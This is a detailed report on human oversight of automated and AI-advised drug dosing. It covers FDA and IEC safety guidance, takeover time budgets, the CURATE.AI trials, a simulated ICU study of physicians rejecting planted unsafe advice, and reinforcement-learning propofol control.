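In a fallback mode, nothing should impede the user from safely taking over the treatment. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider how long the user will take to react, whether they can reach the necessary controls and what training they need. A password on the pump, or a screen that freezes along with the controller, would delay or prevent the takeover. If a laptop runs the algorithm, the nurse should be able to set the pump with its own buttons, and the pump should then ignore commands from the laptop. Before the device goes on sale, the manufacturer should verify that users can carry out the tasks the fallback mode assigns them.

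The guidance is less definite about how a clinician can stop a device that has detected no fault. Its list of system safety features covers fallback modes, entrance and exit criteria, dose limits, logs and alarms, but has no separate entry for a stop control. It recommends training users to switch out of automatic mode when they consider the treatment inappropriate, which assumes that the device lets them do so. A trial sponsor should treat this control as a separate safety feature and test it as thoroughly as the fallback mode, because a plausible but false reading may not trigger the fallback.

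### Alarms, displays and logs

An alarm alerts people when nobody is watching the device. Manufacturers sometimes prefer a quieter message on the screen, and hospitals have good reasons to want fewer alarms. But if a manufacturer relies on a message to control a risk, the FDA considers it part of the alarm system and recommends evaluating it as such. A small yellow banner therefore does not count as protection until tests show that people notice it.

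The user also needs to know which mode the device is in. If the device has switched to a fixed rate but a nurse believes the controller is still running, the nurse will not adjust the dose as the patient's condition changes. The device should alert the user to a change of mode and show the reason for it and what the user can do. If a sensor disconnects, for example, the screen should show how much drug the patient received in automatic mode, the patient's vital-sign history and how to resolve the fault.

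IEC 60601-1-10 sets a lower minimum than the FDA guidance. As amended, the standard requires the user to have access to the current target, the measured variable, the dose and any other patient measurement that the controller uses. The dose shown can be either the controller's output or the amount that the pump delivers, and these can differ. If the line is blocked, the controller's output may be 10 micrograms a minute while the patient gets nothing, and a screen showing that output would still satisfy the clause. The FDA asks for the current and past quantities delivered, which are more useful to someone deciding what to do next.

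The standard requires the equipment to be able to log the same four kinds of value, in detail that reflects the hazards. A log with one entry every five minutes would be nearly useless for a blood-pressure controller, because an overdose could begin and end between two entries. The FDA's list adds changes of mode, the number of clinician interventions and every input to the user interface. In a trial, it makes sense to record the clinician's reason for each intervention as well. Otherwise, the log may show that a physician halved the dose at 02:14, but not whether she distrusted the sensor or was preparing the patient for a scan.

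### Returning to automatic control

A physician who has dosed a patient manually may later want to switch the controller back on. Suppose the device allows at most 30 units of a drug in an hour, the controller has given 20, and the physician has since given 8. The controller should then give no more than 2 units in that hour. If it has no record of the physician's dose, it could give another 10 without exceeding its software limit, and the patient would receive 38 units in an hour.

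The FDA recommends that the device prompt the user for details of the manual treatment before automatic control resumes, so that the safety limits still hold. This depends on a busy person remembering the dose and entering it correctly. A pump that also delivers the manual doses can record them itself, which is more reliable, although staff may still give drugs through another line.

A second problem arises if the software keeps adding up the controller's error while a nurse controls the pump. It may then return to automatic mode with a very large total and deliver a burst of drug. Control engineers call this windup, and they usually prevent it by freezing or resetting the total during manual control. Developers should test the switch back to automatic mode at difficult moments, such as just after a large manual dose, as well as when the patient is stable.

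### When a steady pressure hides a worsening patient

The figures below are invented and apply to the earlier example of internal bleeding. The target pressure is 65 mmHg, the monitor sounds an alarm below 60, and the device gives at most 20 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute.

| Minutes after bleeding starts | Mean blood pressure (mmHg) | Norepinephrine (micrograms per minute) |
|---|---|---|
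| 0 | 65 | 5 |
| 20 | 65 | 9 |
| 40 | 65 | 15 |
| 60 | 57 | 20, the limit |

The patient's blood pressure stays on target for most of an hour. The alarm sounds only when the pump reaches its limit, and by then the patient has lost a lot of blood and the controller can't raise the dose any further. If a nurse had been running the pump at 5 micrograms a minute, the falling pressure might have set off the alarm within the first twenty minutes.

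The target may also no longer be right for the patient. Sriram and colleagues cite a meta-analysis suggesting that adults with traumatic bleeding die less often when doctors tolerate a lower blood pressure for a time, possibly because higher pressure disrupts clots. The lower targets in those trials included a mean pressure of 50 mmHg or more, compared with 65 mmHg or more in the control groups. A controller that holds 65 mmHg in a patient with an undiagnosed bleed could therefore delay the diagnosis and make the bleeding worse. Only somebody who recognises the bleeding can decide to change the target.

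A second automatic device can make an error by the first harder to notice. Many anaesthetics lower blood pressure, so if an anaesthesia controller gives too much, a blood-pressure controller may mask the effect by giving more norepinephrine. Each device could show its own variable on target. The FDA recommends that developers study interactions between control loops that clinicians may use together, and gives this pair of treatments as an example.

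The obvious remedy is to display the recent dose next to the pressure, as the guidance recommends. A trend is more helpful than a single number, because 15 micrograms a minute means something different if the dose has tripled in forty minutes than if it has been stable all day. An alarm for any rise of more than 50% within thirty minutes would draw attention to the trend, and in this example it would have sounded before the twentieth minute. It would also sound for some patients who simply need more drug, so developers would have to tune it using real dosing records. Even with some false alarms, it would be better than discovering the problem only when the dose reaches its limit.

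### Testing the device and its users

No trial can expose a device to every dangerous combination of patient and fault, so developers start with simulations. In fully virtual tests, software simulates the patient, the sensor, the controller and the pump. In hardware-in-the-loop tests, the real device treats a simulated patient, which can reveal delays and mechanical limits that the virtual tests missed. Animal studies and clinical trials can then address what the models leave out.

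Sriram and colleagues followed roughly this path, and their results show how much performance can change from one stage to the next. In 10,000 simulated runs from five different starting pressures, the controller brought 95% of virtual patients within 5 mmHg of the target after about five simulated minutes. On the bench, where a 100-millilitre bag of saline represented the circulation, the pressure was on target 91% of the time. In pigs, it was on target 94% of the time with clevidipine but only 57% with norepinephrine, and no norepinephrine run settled within 5 mmHg of the target.

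The pigs were undergoing surgery for another purpose, which may explain some of the shortfall. The bench rig was also unrealistically easy to control, because fluid changed the pressure instantly, whereas drugs take time to act. Good results from a model are therefore weak evidence unless the model behaves like a patient. The FDA recommends checking a model's predictions against data that the developers did not use to build it. The IEC requires manufacturers to justify any mathematical model they use, taking account of differences between patients and changes within one patient, and to describe the model's uncertainty.

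Testing with the people who will use the device is just as important for override and stop. If the instructions tell the user to recognise an emerging danger and intervene, the manufacturer should provide results showing that relying on the user adequately controls the risk. For a treating physician, this may be the most important recommendation in the guidance. Under it, a stop control and a warning in the manual are not enough, and the company has to show that people with ordinary training notice the danger and act correctly.

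Most such tests use simulated patients, because researchers cannot deliberately endanger real ones. To catch errors that appear only in real use, the guidance recommends that clinical studies record how users respond when faults occur and the device enters a fallback mode. It also suggests letting trainees experience complacency, failed alarms and rare emergencies in practice sessions. Trainees who miss a simulated failure may check the next device more carefully, though the guidance gives no data on how long this effect lasts.

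### Is there time to take over?

The FDA asks manufacturers to consider the user's reaction time but does not provide a calculation. One way to make the question precise is to add up the time that each step of a takeover requires. Human takeover can protect the patient only if

*t*(detect) + *t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) + *t*(wane) < *t*(harm)

All the times run from the start of the fault. The device must first detect a problem, and then a person must notice the alarm, decide what to do and change the pump. The last term on the left is the time until the drug's effect has worn off enough for the pressure to stop moving in the dangerous direction.

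In the first example, a patient recovering from shock is receiving norepinephrine when the blood pressure signal disappears. The device sounds an alarm and holds the infusion at a fixed rate. The patient needs less and less of the drug, so that rate becomes too high, and blood pressure would reach a harmful level after 15 minutes.

In the second case, clevidipine is lowering the blood pressure of a patient with bleeding in the brain when the monitor freezes and keeps sending the same high value. The controller's accumulated error grows, so it raises the dose while the true pressure falls. Because the monitor is still sending a signal, the first alarm comes only when the dose has been rising for a minute without apparent response.

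| Step | Norepinephrine, lost signal | Clevidipine, frozen reading |
|---|---|---|
| Device detects the problem | 15 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Nurse notices the alarm | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Nurse decides what to do | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Nurse changes or stops the infusion | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Drug effect wanes enough | 135 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Total | 5 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
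| Harm begins | 15 minutes | 2 minutes |

The drug times come from a study of pigs by Sriram and colleagues. The mean rise time, a measure of how quickly a controller moves a variable to its target, was 2.25 minutes for norepinephrine and 1 minute for clevidipine. The table assumes that the drugs wear off as quickly as they took effect under automatic control, which may be optimistic. The 15 seconds for a lost signal allows for three missed readings at the bench monitor's five-second interval. The other times are illustrative, and a developer would have to replace the human ones with measurements from the ward where the device will run.

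The two minutes to harm in the clevidipine case is also an estimate. The drug lowered the pigs' mean pressure by more than 15 mmHg, with a rise time of a minute. If the pressure kept falling at that pace, and if harm began after a fall of 30 mmHg, the nurse would have about two minutes. A pump running at its maximum could lower it faster. In an American registry that Sriram and colleagues cite, 6% of patients with high blood pressure and a neurological emergency had their pressure fall so low that staff had to stop the drug. Mortality among them was 3.5 times as high, although they may have been sicker to begin with.

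Human takeover works in the norepinephrine case. The nurse would have enough time even if the drug's effect took twelve minutes to wane instead of the assumed 2.25. In the clevidipine case, detection and waning use up the full two minutes, so even a nurse who reacted instantly would be too late, and more training or a louder alarm wouldn't help.

An automatic limit can slow the harm. If the device restricts dose increases so that even a sensitive patient's pressure falls by no more than 5 mmHg a minute, a fall of 30 mmHg would take at least six minutes, and the nurse would finish with at least a minute and a half to spare. A low enough ceiling on the infusion rate could prevent the fall from reaching 30 mmHg. The device could also check for frozen readings, since a living patient's pressure is never constant. If it found the fault in 15 seconds and paused the infusion automatically, the total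 would be 75 seconds.

The limit has to apply to the dose. In simulations, Sriram and colleagues controlled how quickly the pressure fell by giving the controller a series of intermediate targets along a planned curve. This is a good method when the sensor works, but if the reading froze, each new target would only increase the apparent error, and the dose would continue to rise.

Too strict a limit would harm other patients. When the aorta tears, guidelines call for a systolic pressure below 120 mmHg within 20 minutes, and a controller that lowers the pressure very gradually might miss that target. A physician could set the limit to allow a faster drop for such a patient, but this would also shorten the time staff have to take over. The protocol could then require a nurse to stay at the bedside until the pressure is stable.

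Even when staff take over in time, the patient's blood pressure may be poorly controlled afterwards. Sriram and colleagues cite a study in which intensive care nurses, following detailed instructions for norepinephrine, took a median of 32 minutes to reach the desired pressure. In a trial of similar drugs, more than two-thirds of hourly readings were outside the target range. A device that switches to manual control at every brief disturbance could therefore do more harm than one that safely keeps running through them. Developers have to count unnecessary fallbacks as well as missed faults.

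### Where the guidance stops

The FDA wrote its guidance for companies seeking permission to sell a device. The agency notes that many of the recommendations can also support an application to begin a trial, but it gives no specific advice on how to run one. An early prototype might reasonably lack a finished alarm system if an engineer and a physician stay beside the patient throughout, but the guidance doesn't specify which features must be ready for the first participant. Sponsors can ask the agency through its Q-Submission process, a formal way to get feedback before applying.

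For machine learning, the guidance asks manufacturers to describe the model, the training process and the data, and to show that the patients in the data resemble those who will use the device. It is not intended to give specific recommendations on machine learning in a controller, and directs developers to the Q-Submission process for their design and test plans. The IEC standard explicitly covers neural networks and controllers that adapt as they run, so a company cannot claim that a learned controller is exempt. Independent dose limits, which restrict the dose however the software calculated it, are especially valuable here because engineers may find it hard to predict what such a controller will do with an unusual patient.

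The guidance says that elements of it may apply to implants such as pacemakers and nerve stimulators, but it leaves out additional considerations, such as those arising from long-term use. A patient at home with an implanted stimulator has no nurse to answer an alarm, so several of the human steps in the time budget could take days instead of seconds. The fallback mode then has to be safe for much longer, and a pacemaker recall discussed later shows that it may not be.

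The standard is likely to change as well. When the IEC prepared the 2020 amendment, it put off less urgent issues to a second edition, which it expected after 2024. A catalogue entry dated 12 January 2026 lists the standard under the stage code that ISO uses for standards due for revision. A company that designs its stop control around the current edition may have to meet a different one by the time it applies to sell the device.

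## Physician approval of each dose: CURATE.AI and a simulation with unsafe advice

A physician using an advisory system doesn't need a stop button to refuse a dose, because she can prescribe something else. But if she approves whatever the software recommends, the patient is no safer than with an unsupervised pump. Her approval records would look the same as those of a colleague who checked each dose and agreed with it.

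### One patient's dose-response curve

CURATE.AI, a dosing platform developed at the National University of Singapore, calculates each patient's dose from that patient's own data alone. Its developers took the findings of an earlier neural network study and reduced them to a quadratic equation, according to *Artificial intelligence applications in oxaliplatin-based chemotherapy for colon cancer*, a review. For a single drug, the equation is

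response = *u* + *v* × dose + *w* × dose²

The response is what the drug is meant to change, such as blood pressure, and the constants *u*, *v* and *w* differ from patient to patient. *Preliminary insights into artificial intelligence guided dosing in hypertension and diabetes* (Sumner, Motani and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer version for several drugs, with an extra term for each pair that might interact.

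Finding three constants requires measurements at three or more doses. In an invented example, a man's systolic blood pressure (the upper number) is 142 mmHg on 2.5 mg of amlodipine a day, 130 on 5 mg and 126 on 10 mg. Only one quadratic curve passes through all three points, and its lowest point is about 124 mmHg at 8.25 mg. The software searches only the drug's standard dose range and makes a recommendation only if the curve falls below the physician's target. It rounds 8.25 mg to the nearest available dose, 7.5 mg. If the target is 125 mmHg, the software recommends 7.5 mg because the curve is just below the target at that dose.

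If the middle reading had been 134 instead of 130, the curve would still be falling at 10 mg, the top of the range, where it would reach 126. No permitted dose would meet the target, so the software would recommend nothing. Blood pressure can easily vary by 4 mmHg between readings, and because three points determine the curve exactly, the fit cannot show that one of them was unusual. The curve also goes out of date as the disease changes or the patient starts another drug, and the software then needs new measurements.

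The physician chooses the doses that supply the calibration data and can set the target. After the software makes its recommendation, she decides what to prescribe.

### The cancer trial

*Personalized dose selection platform for patients with solid tumors* (2025) reports a trial designed mainly to test whether this kind of dosing was feasible. The ten participants had advanced tumours, and their treatment was meant to relieve symptoms and improve quality of life, according to Clinical Research News' *AI Platform Could Aid Precision Dosing for Multiple Conditions* (2025). The software tracked blood levels of two tumour markers, CEA and CA125.

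Oncologists have traditionally given chemotherapy at the highest dose patients can tolerate. According to its protocol, *Personalised, Rational, Efficacy-Driven Cancer Drug Dosing via an Artificial Intelligence SystEm (PRECISE)*, the trial used treatments containing capecitabine partly because many patients tolerate the maximum dose of that drug badly. Physicians therefore already had a reason to welcome a recommendation for a lower dose. The trial's registration, in Veeva's *PRECISE CURATE.AI Pilot Clinical Trial*, also limited the software to a set safety range.

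Three physicians made the dosing decisions, and a research coordinator passed them the recommendations. Between August 2020 and September 2022, the physicians accepted 97.2% of the recommended doses, according to NUS Medicine's *Right patient, right dose, right time*, an account from the developers' university. Some patients received doses about 20% lower on average.

The acceptance rate leaves out decisions in which the software played no part. By January 2022, physicians had made 40 dosing decisions in the trial. They had considered the software's advice in 27 and accepted it in 26, an interim acceptance rate of 96%. In some of the other 13, the first dose was due too soon after the patient joined, and in others the patient's medical circumstances were too complex. The software's recommendation became the prescription in only 65% of all decisions. The acceptance rate doesn't count setting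 the software aside for a complicated patient as a refusal, although that may be the most valuable judgement a supervising physician makes.

### The pilot in hypertension and diabetes

Sumner and colleagues tried the same platform in the outpatient clinics of a Singapore hospital between February 2022 and October 2023. They hoped to recruit 40 people with high blood pressure or type 2 diabetes but recruited 18, of whom only three completed calibration. Most patients were stable, so their physicians had little reason to try the different doses that the software needed before it could recommend one. Even with suitable patients, physicians seemed reluctant to change an established dose more often than usual.

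For one of the three patients, a man with diabetes, the data yielded no usable recommendation. The other two had four visits each. For a 30-year-old man with high blood pressure, the software recommended 7.5 mg of amlodipine at every visit, and the physician prescribed it each time. For a 62-year-old woman with diabetes, it recommended 36 to 38 units of insulin at each visit. The physician prescribed 34 units at the first three visits and 38 at the fourth. The physicians' doses matched the software's at five of the eight visits.

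The paper doesn't give reasons for the three refusals. The physician may have feared low blood glucose, which can be dangerous within hours, while slightly high glucose usually does its damage over years. The recommendation also depended on which measurement the researchers used. It was 36 units based on the share of time the woman's glucose spent in the desired range, and 38 based on the variability of her glucose. HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over roughly three months, produced no recommendation. The physician eventually prescribed 38 units, which means that either the software had been right earlier or the patient's needs had changed. A one-line note from the physician at each visit might have shown which explanation was correct.

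The perfect agreement in the other patient is also weaker evidence than it looks. Neither dose ever changed, so the last three visits largely repeated the first. One of the four methods of analysing his blood pressure pointed to 10 mg at three of the visits, but the researchers recommended the dose that most of their analyses supported.

### What a high acceptance rate proves

Two physicians could each accept 97.2% of 1,000 recommendations but differ greatly in how many harmful ones they catch. Suppose one physician's software makes 28 harmful recommendations, and she refuses exactly those. If the other physician's software makes 100 harmful recommendations and he refuses 28 recommendations more or less at random, he would catch about three of the harmful ones, and the other 97 would reach patients.

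A small trial is not enough to tell these physicians apart. An acceptance rate of 97.2% could mean 35 acceptances out of 36, for example. If software made a harmful error in 1% of its recommendations, there would be about a 70% chance of no harmful errors in 36 recommendations. In that case, physicians could approve all 36 unread without any patient coming to harm.

The cancer trial's figure shows that physicians were willing to use the software and seldom found its doses unreasonable, which is a useful result for a feasibility trial. If each physician had also written down a dose before seeing the recommendation, the record would show whether they agreed with the software or deferred to it. To test whether physicians notice harmful advice, researchers need to know which advice is harmful, and the surest way is to insert harmful advice deliberately.

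### Planting unsafe advice on a simulated ward

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often lowers blood pressure. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors such as norepinephrine, but nobody knows the best doses for an individual patient. The AI Clinician is a reinforcement learning system that learned a dosing policy from records of past intensive care patients. Such a system typically gives each possible dose a *Q-value*, an estimate of how well the patient will eventually do if given that dose next and the best available doses after that. It recommends the dose with the highest Q-value.

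An earlier study, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, used the AI Clinician as its example and found that AI advice shifted the doses physicians chose in written cases. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, the same group (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) placed 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart, a nurse played by a researcher and a screen showing AI advice. The researchers wrote the advice themselves instead of using the AI Clinician's, so that they could control which recommendations were unsafe.

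Each physician saw six patients. For each patient, the physician did an examination, chose doses of fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour, and said how confident they were and whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion. The screen then showed the AI's doses, and the physician could revise their own. Finally, the researchers asked whether the physician would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. This question made the study a rough test of how physicians would supervise a closed-loop system, although the AI only gave advice.

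Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were unsafe. The first was always safe, to build some trust. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses. In one case, the AI recommended sharply increasing the vasopressor dose for a patient whose blood pressure was already high and whose heart valves were infected and leaking.

| Response | Unsafe advice (76 cases) | Safe advice (152 cases) |
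|---|---|---|
| Would stop the AI's doses | 83% | 29% |
| Wanted a senior or second opinion after seeing the advice | 57% | 36% |

According to the paper's abstract, clinicians rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes physicians who asked for another opinion and would not have stopped the dose themselves. Physicians would have stopped 83% on their own, so about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead unless a colleague intervened.

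Even 83% may be an overestimate for ordinary practice. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that choosing such extreme doses could have inflated the figure. The physicians also knew that the tool had never been tested prospectively, had no time pressure and had committed to a dose before seeing the AI's recommendation. A physician who sees the recommendation first may never form an independent view to compare it with.

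These results give real estimates for two quantities in the earlier calculation of when override helps: the share of errors caught (83%) and the share of sound decisions wrongly overridden (29%). If a system made one harmful error in a thousand decisions, supervision like this would do more good than harm only if a caught error would have done about 350 times as much harm as a needless override. The required ratio in the earlier invented example was about twenty.

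The figure of 350 probably makes supervision look worse than it is. A third of the advice in the simulation was unsafe, so physicians may have been more suspicious than they would be of a reliable system. They also disagreed widely about doses before seeing any advice, so many of the "needless" stops would have replaced one reasonable dose with another and done almost no harm. The 29% is still a concern for a closed-loop device, because frequent stops would mean frequent switching between automatic and manual control.

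### How the unsafe advice influenced doses

A physician can reject a recommendation and still move towards it. Festor and colleagues measured this pull as

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose)

If a physician first chooses 0.10 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, sees advice to give 0.50 and settles on 0.18, the influence is 0.2, because she has moved a fifth of the way to the advised dose. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. But the unsafe doses were further from what physicians would normally give, so the same influence could change the prescription more. Norepinephrine doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, although fluid doses shifted less after unsafe advice. A trial that records only whether the physician accepted a dose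 would miss these shifts.

Physicians who moved furthest towards the unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion. Junior physicians asked far more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), and with those requests included, both groups stopped or escalated more than 90% of the unsafe recommendations. But the experiment had no senior colleague to answer the requests, so it doesn't show how often one would have caught the error. Physicians had also wanted another opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice, so the AI may not have prompted some of the requests counted in these totals. At night, when the senior physician is at home, a request for help may not get an answer in time.

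In one of the two unsafe cases, the simulated nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two physicians, both junior, then accepted unsafe doses they had intended to stop. Two out of 38 is too few for a reliable rate, but it shows that physicians may reverse a decision to stop under pressure from a confident colleague.

### Whether explanations helped

Developers often propose that AI explain its advice so that users can spot mistakes. The simulation's screen showed four explanations with every recommendation: how far its Q-value exceeded those of the alternatives, the predicted change in the patient's risk of death, the five patient measurements that mattered most, and the three most influential past cases.

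*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from the half of the physicians whose eye-tracking data were usable. Their eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the difference came from looking at the recommendation. Their eyes settled on each explanation an average of 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, but the study was too small to distinguish this difference from chance. Physicians rated the explanations an average of 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but the ones they rated highly weren't the ones they looked at most. They also didn't look back at the chart or monitor noticeably more after unsafe advice.

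Physicians may have compared the AI's dose with their own and become suspicious when the two were far apart, without trying to work out what had gone wrong. This would work well for extreme doses but badly for subtle errors. The experiment can't show that explanations are useless, because every physician saw them. Still, sponsors should not count an explanation as a safeguard until they have shown that it helps people catch more errors.

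Errors that look reasonable may be harder to catch. In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians trained in using AI diagnosed cases with advice from a language model. Those who saw some deliberately flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower, after adjustment, than those whose advice contained no errors. The size of the effect may not carry over to dosing, but the FDA's advice to design against automation bias looks justified even for trained users.

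### Is the clinician in the loop a flawed safeguard?

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., BMJ, May 2026) sharply criticizes relying on clinicians to catch AI errors. It argues that this practice shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and that it assumes busy clinicians can care for their patients and also reliably correct a complex system. In one example, a specialist judges a thyroid nodule to be harmless, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the AI's view, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to justify and document her decision, and she may be liable if the AI was right.

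Similarly, the Lancet article *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026) describes much human oversight as symbolic because time pressure and automation bias reduce it to cursory approval. The investor Vinod Khosla, the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel and a co-author draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same weakness. According to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, they argue that AI working alone could outperform physicians who use it, so keeping physicians in the loop may make care worse.

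The simulation partly supports the critics. Even under generous conditions, physicians would have let about one in six dangerous doses through. They would have stopped the rest, so their approval is worth keeping, but not as the only safeguard. The BMJ's point about responsibility seems right to me only if developers use the clinician as a substitute for their own safeguards. CURATE.AI's safety range is one such safeguard, and it blocks gross overdoses even when no one is paying attention. But a range would not block an ordinary vasopressor dose that is wrong for a patient whose blood pressure is already high, and physicians add the most by catching errors like this.

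A commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, sets four conditions for effective oversight: the clinician must know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it and be able to intervene in practice.

The CURATE.AI trials did best on authority and the ability to intervene. The physician made the final decision, and the insulin refusals show that at least one physician used that power. Refusing a dose is also easy before the patient receives it, but once a patient has gone home with several weeks of tablets, changing the dose requires contacting the patient.

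Physicians mostly had enough time to review the recommendations, since the cancer treatment ran in three-week cycles and the clinic visits were monthly, although in the cancer trial the first dose was sometimes given too soon for them to consider the software's advice. The main weakness was how much they knew about each recommendation. A physician can understand a curve through three points, but in both trials other people passed on the recommendations, and the platform in the clinic pilot had no interface for physicians. A dose passed on by a coordinator doesn't show how uncertain the curve behind it is.

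Physicians had ample time in the simulation, averaging about five and a half minutes per patient among those with eye-tracking data. They received little information about the AI system, which was fictitious. Two gave in to the nurse, which suggests that physicians may not always exercise their formal authority. The simulation did not test whether physicians could intervene in practice, because they only said what they would do and never had to find a control or take over a running pump.

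*Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, adds independence to a similar list of conditions. In the simulation, physicians gave their own dose before seeing the advice, which protected their independence, and an advisory system could easily use the same order. This would take a little longer each time, but it would give physicians something to compare the advice with. Some unsafe advice still got through in the simulation, so meeting these conditions gives physicians a fair chance of catching errors but doesn't guarantee it.

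### Attention after months of good advice

None of these studies shows how physicians behave after a system has been right for months. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, warns of *vigilance decrement*, in which clinicians watch an AI less closely because it rarely errs, and then miss the few errors it makes.

The *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), from the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, raises the same concern. The AI Airlock lets the regulator and companies study how existing rules apply to new medical AI. Its second phase examined seven products, none of which set drug doses. The report concludes that users may check a system less closely as it proves reliable, so companies should not treat human oversight as a fixed safety control.

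The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. One of the products, TORTUS, writes up medical consultations and achieved a precision of 0.989 in real use. Workshop participants said users might check such reliable output less carefully over time, but the report contains no measurements of a decline and is not formal guidance. The concern is plausible, and a dosing trial that relies on physician approval should test whether physicians check doses less carefully over time.

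According to the report, how long people spend reviewing an output and how much they edit it are indirect signs of attention. Both are easy to log, but a short review may reflect experience as much as neglect. A dosing trial could test attention more directly by occasionally showing physicians a deliberately wrong recommendation and having a pharmacist block the dose if they accept it. An ethics committee would have to weigh the deception and be sure that the block could not fail. The sponsor would learn whether physicians catch as many errors in the twelfth month as in the first.

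## Automated anaesthesia with a physician in the room

An anaesthetist supervising an automatic pump can't refuse a dose beforehand, because the drug is usually in the patient by the time she sees the new rate on the screen. But the pump, the patient's airway and the emergency drugs are all within her reach, so she can end automatic control and start treating its effects within seconds.

### Dosing from a brain-activity index

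General anaesthesia combines several effects, including unconsciousness, immobility and pain relief. Automated systems mostly control unconsciousness, which anaesthetists call hypnosis, by adjusting the infusion of a drug that acts and wears off quickly, such as propofol.

The controller needs a number for how deeply unconscious the patient is. Many systems use the bispectral index, or BIS, which a monitor calculates from sensors on the forehead. It runs from 100 in someone fully awake to 0 when the monitor detects no brain activity, and a common target during surgery is 40 to 60. Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia* (2014) that the developers of the index matched features of brain recordings to clinicians' assessments of sedated people. A reading of 50 therefore means that the patient's brain activity resembles that of people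 whom clinicians judged to be unconscious, and this estimate of consciousness is sometimes poor.

As in the insulin loop, the controller raises the dose when the reading is above its target and lowers it when the reading is below. This is difficult because propofol's effect on the index takes an average of 2.7 minutes to peak. A controller programmed to assume a full response after thirty seconds will give too much, and the patient will end up too deeply unconscious. No infusion rate removes propofol from the blood, so the controller can only stop the pump and wait while the drug spreads into other tissues and the body breaks it down. Two earlier research groups saw the index swing above and below its target under automatic control.

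### What the anaesthetist can see

The index can read too high because of facial muscle activity or too low because of natural sleep, and head injuries and low body temperature also affect it. If the patient is breathing without a ventilator, a falsely high reading is the more dangerous error, because the controller responds by giving more propofol, which suppresses breathing. If the patient is on a ventilator and paralysed by a drug, a falsely low reading may be worse, because the controller gives too little propofol and the patient can wake up during surgery, unable to move. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.13% of surgical patients, about 1 in 770, have some unintended awareness.

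Even when the index is correct, the patient may need a different drug. Rapid fluctuations in the index seem to predict how patients will react to pain, and propofol doesn't relieve pain. If the index jumps as the surgeon cuts, an anaesthetist may give an opioid, but a controller connected only to a propofol pump can only make the patient more deeply unconscious. The anaesthetist also knows when the surgeon is about to cut and can watch the patient's chest, face, heart rate and blood pressure. A controller that receives only the index can't detect most of these signs.

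Emery Brown, an anaesthetist and neuroscientist who helped develop a machine-learning method for dosing propofol, told MIT News that such algorithms would let anaesthetists watch patients more carefully and almost continuously.

### The Stanford volunteer study

In 2014, Moore and colleagues published what they believed was the first use of reinforcement learning to control a drug in people. Their software learned from a simulated patient, since an untrained algorithm would have given dangerous doses to a real one. Every five seconds it received the index, calculated the distance from the target and the direction of change, and chose one of 15 infusion rates. It then received a reward:

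reward = −|smoothed index − target|

The highest possible reward was zero, given when the index was exactly on target. The software built a table of Q-values, or estimates of long-term success, through trial and error and used it to choose each rate. Training took about a week on a desktop computer and covered 50 million simulated sessions of about 83 minutes each, or nearly 8,000 years of anaesthesia.

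The reward depends only on the index, so a dose that keeps the index at 50 gets the same reward whether or not the patient stops breathing. The software had no data on breathing or blood pressure from which to learn the difference, so the people in the room had to protect the volunteers from dangerous changes in either.

The only dose limit in the paper is an infusion rate of 0 to 6 millilitres a minute. At the usual concentration of 10 milligrams per millilitre, the pump could have delivered 60 milligrams a minute, or 162 milligrams in the 2.7 minutes before the first of the drug reached its peak effect. That is 2.2 milligrams per kilogram for the 75-kilogram simulated patient, roughly what an anaesthetist uses to make a healthy adult unconscious. The limit didn't change with body weight, so the lightest volunteer, at 50 kilograms, could have received 3.2 milligrams per kilogram. A weight-adjusted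 limit on the total dose over a few minutes would have given better protection.

Fifteen healthy volunteers aged 18 to 26 took part in an operating room with standard anaesthetic monitoring. An anaesthetist switched on automatic control with a target of either 40 or 60. After 15 minutes at the target, the researchers applied a painful electrical stimulus to the volunteer's thigh to imitate surgery, then let the controller run for another 15 minutes. They repeated the procedure at the other target before switching automatic control off. The paper mentions a screen for the clinician but gives no criteria for taking over.

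The researchers wanted the index to stay within 5 points of the target at least 80% of the time. Their summary gives a median of 85.5%, but the results they list for each volunteer have a median of about 76%, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. By the individual results, the controller met the goal at the lighter target of 60 (89%) but missed it at the deeper target of 40 (67%). One volunteer, who had a cold and coughed hard, was in range only 28% of the time at 40. Control was probably harder at 40 because extra propofol changes the index less at that depth and because tissues keep releasing the drug after the pump stops.

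Clinicians had to step in for five of the eight volunteers whose target went from 40 to 60. In the case the paper describes in detail, the controller correctly stopped the infusion to let the volunteer become less deeply unconscious. Ten minutes later the index was still near 40, although a mathematical model based on the doses predicted about 87, close to full wakefulness. The clinical team suspected that the volunteer had fallen into natural sleep, so a clinician told the volunteer to wake up and briefly shook their shoulder. The index rose quickly, and the controller started giving propofol again.

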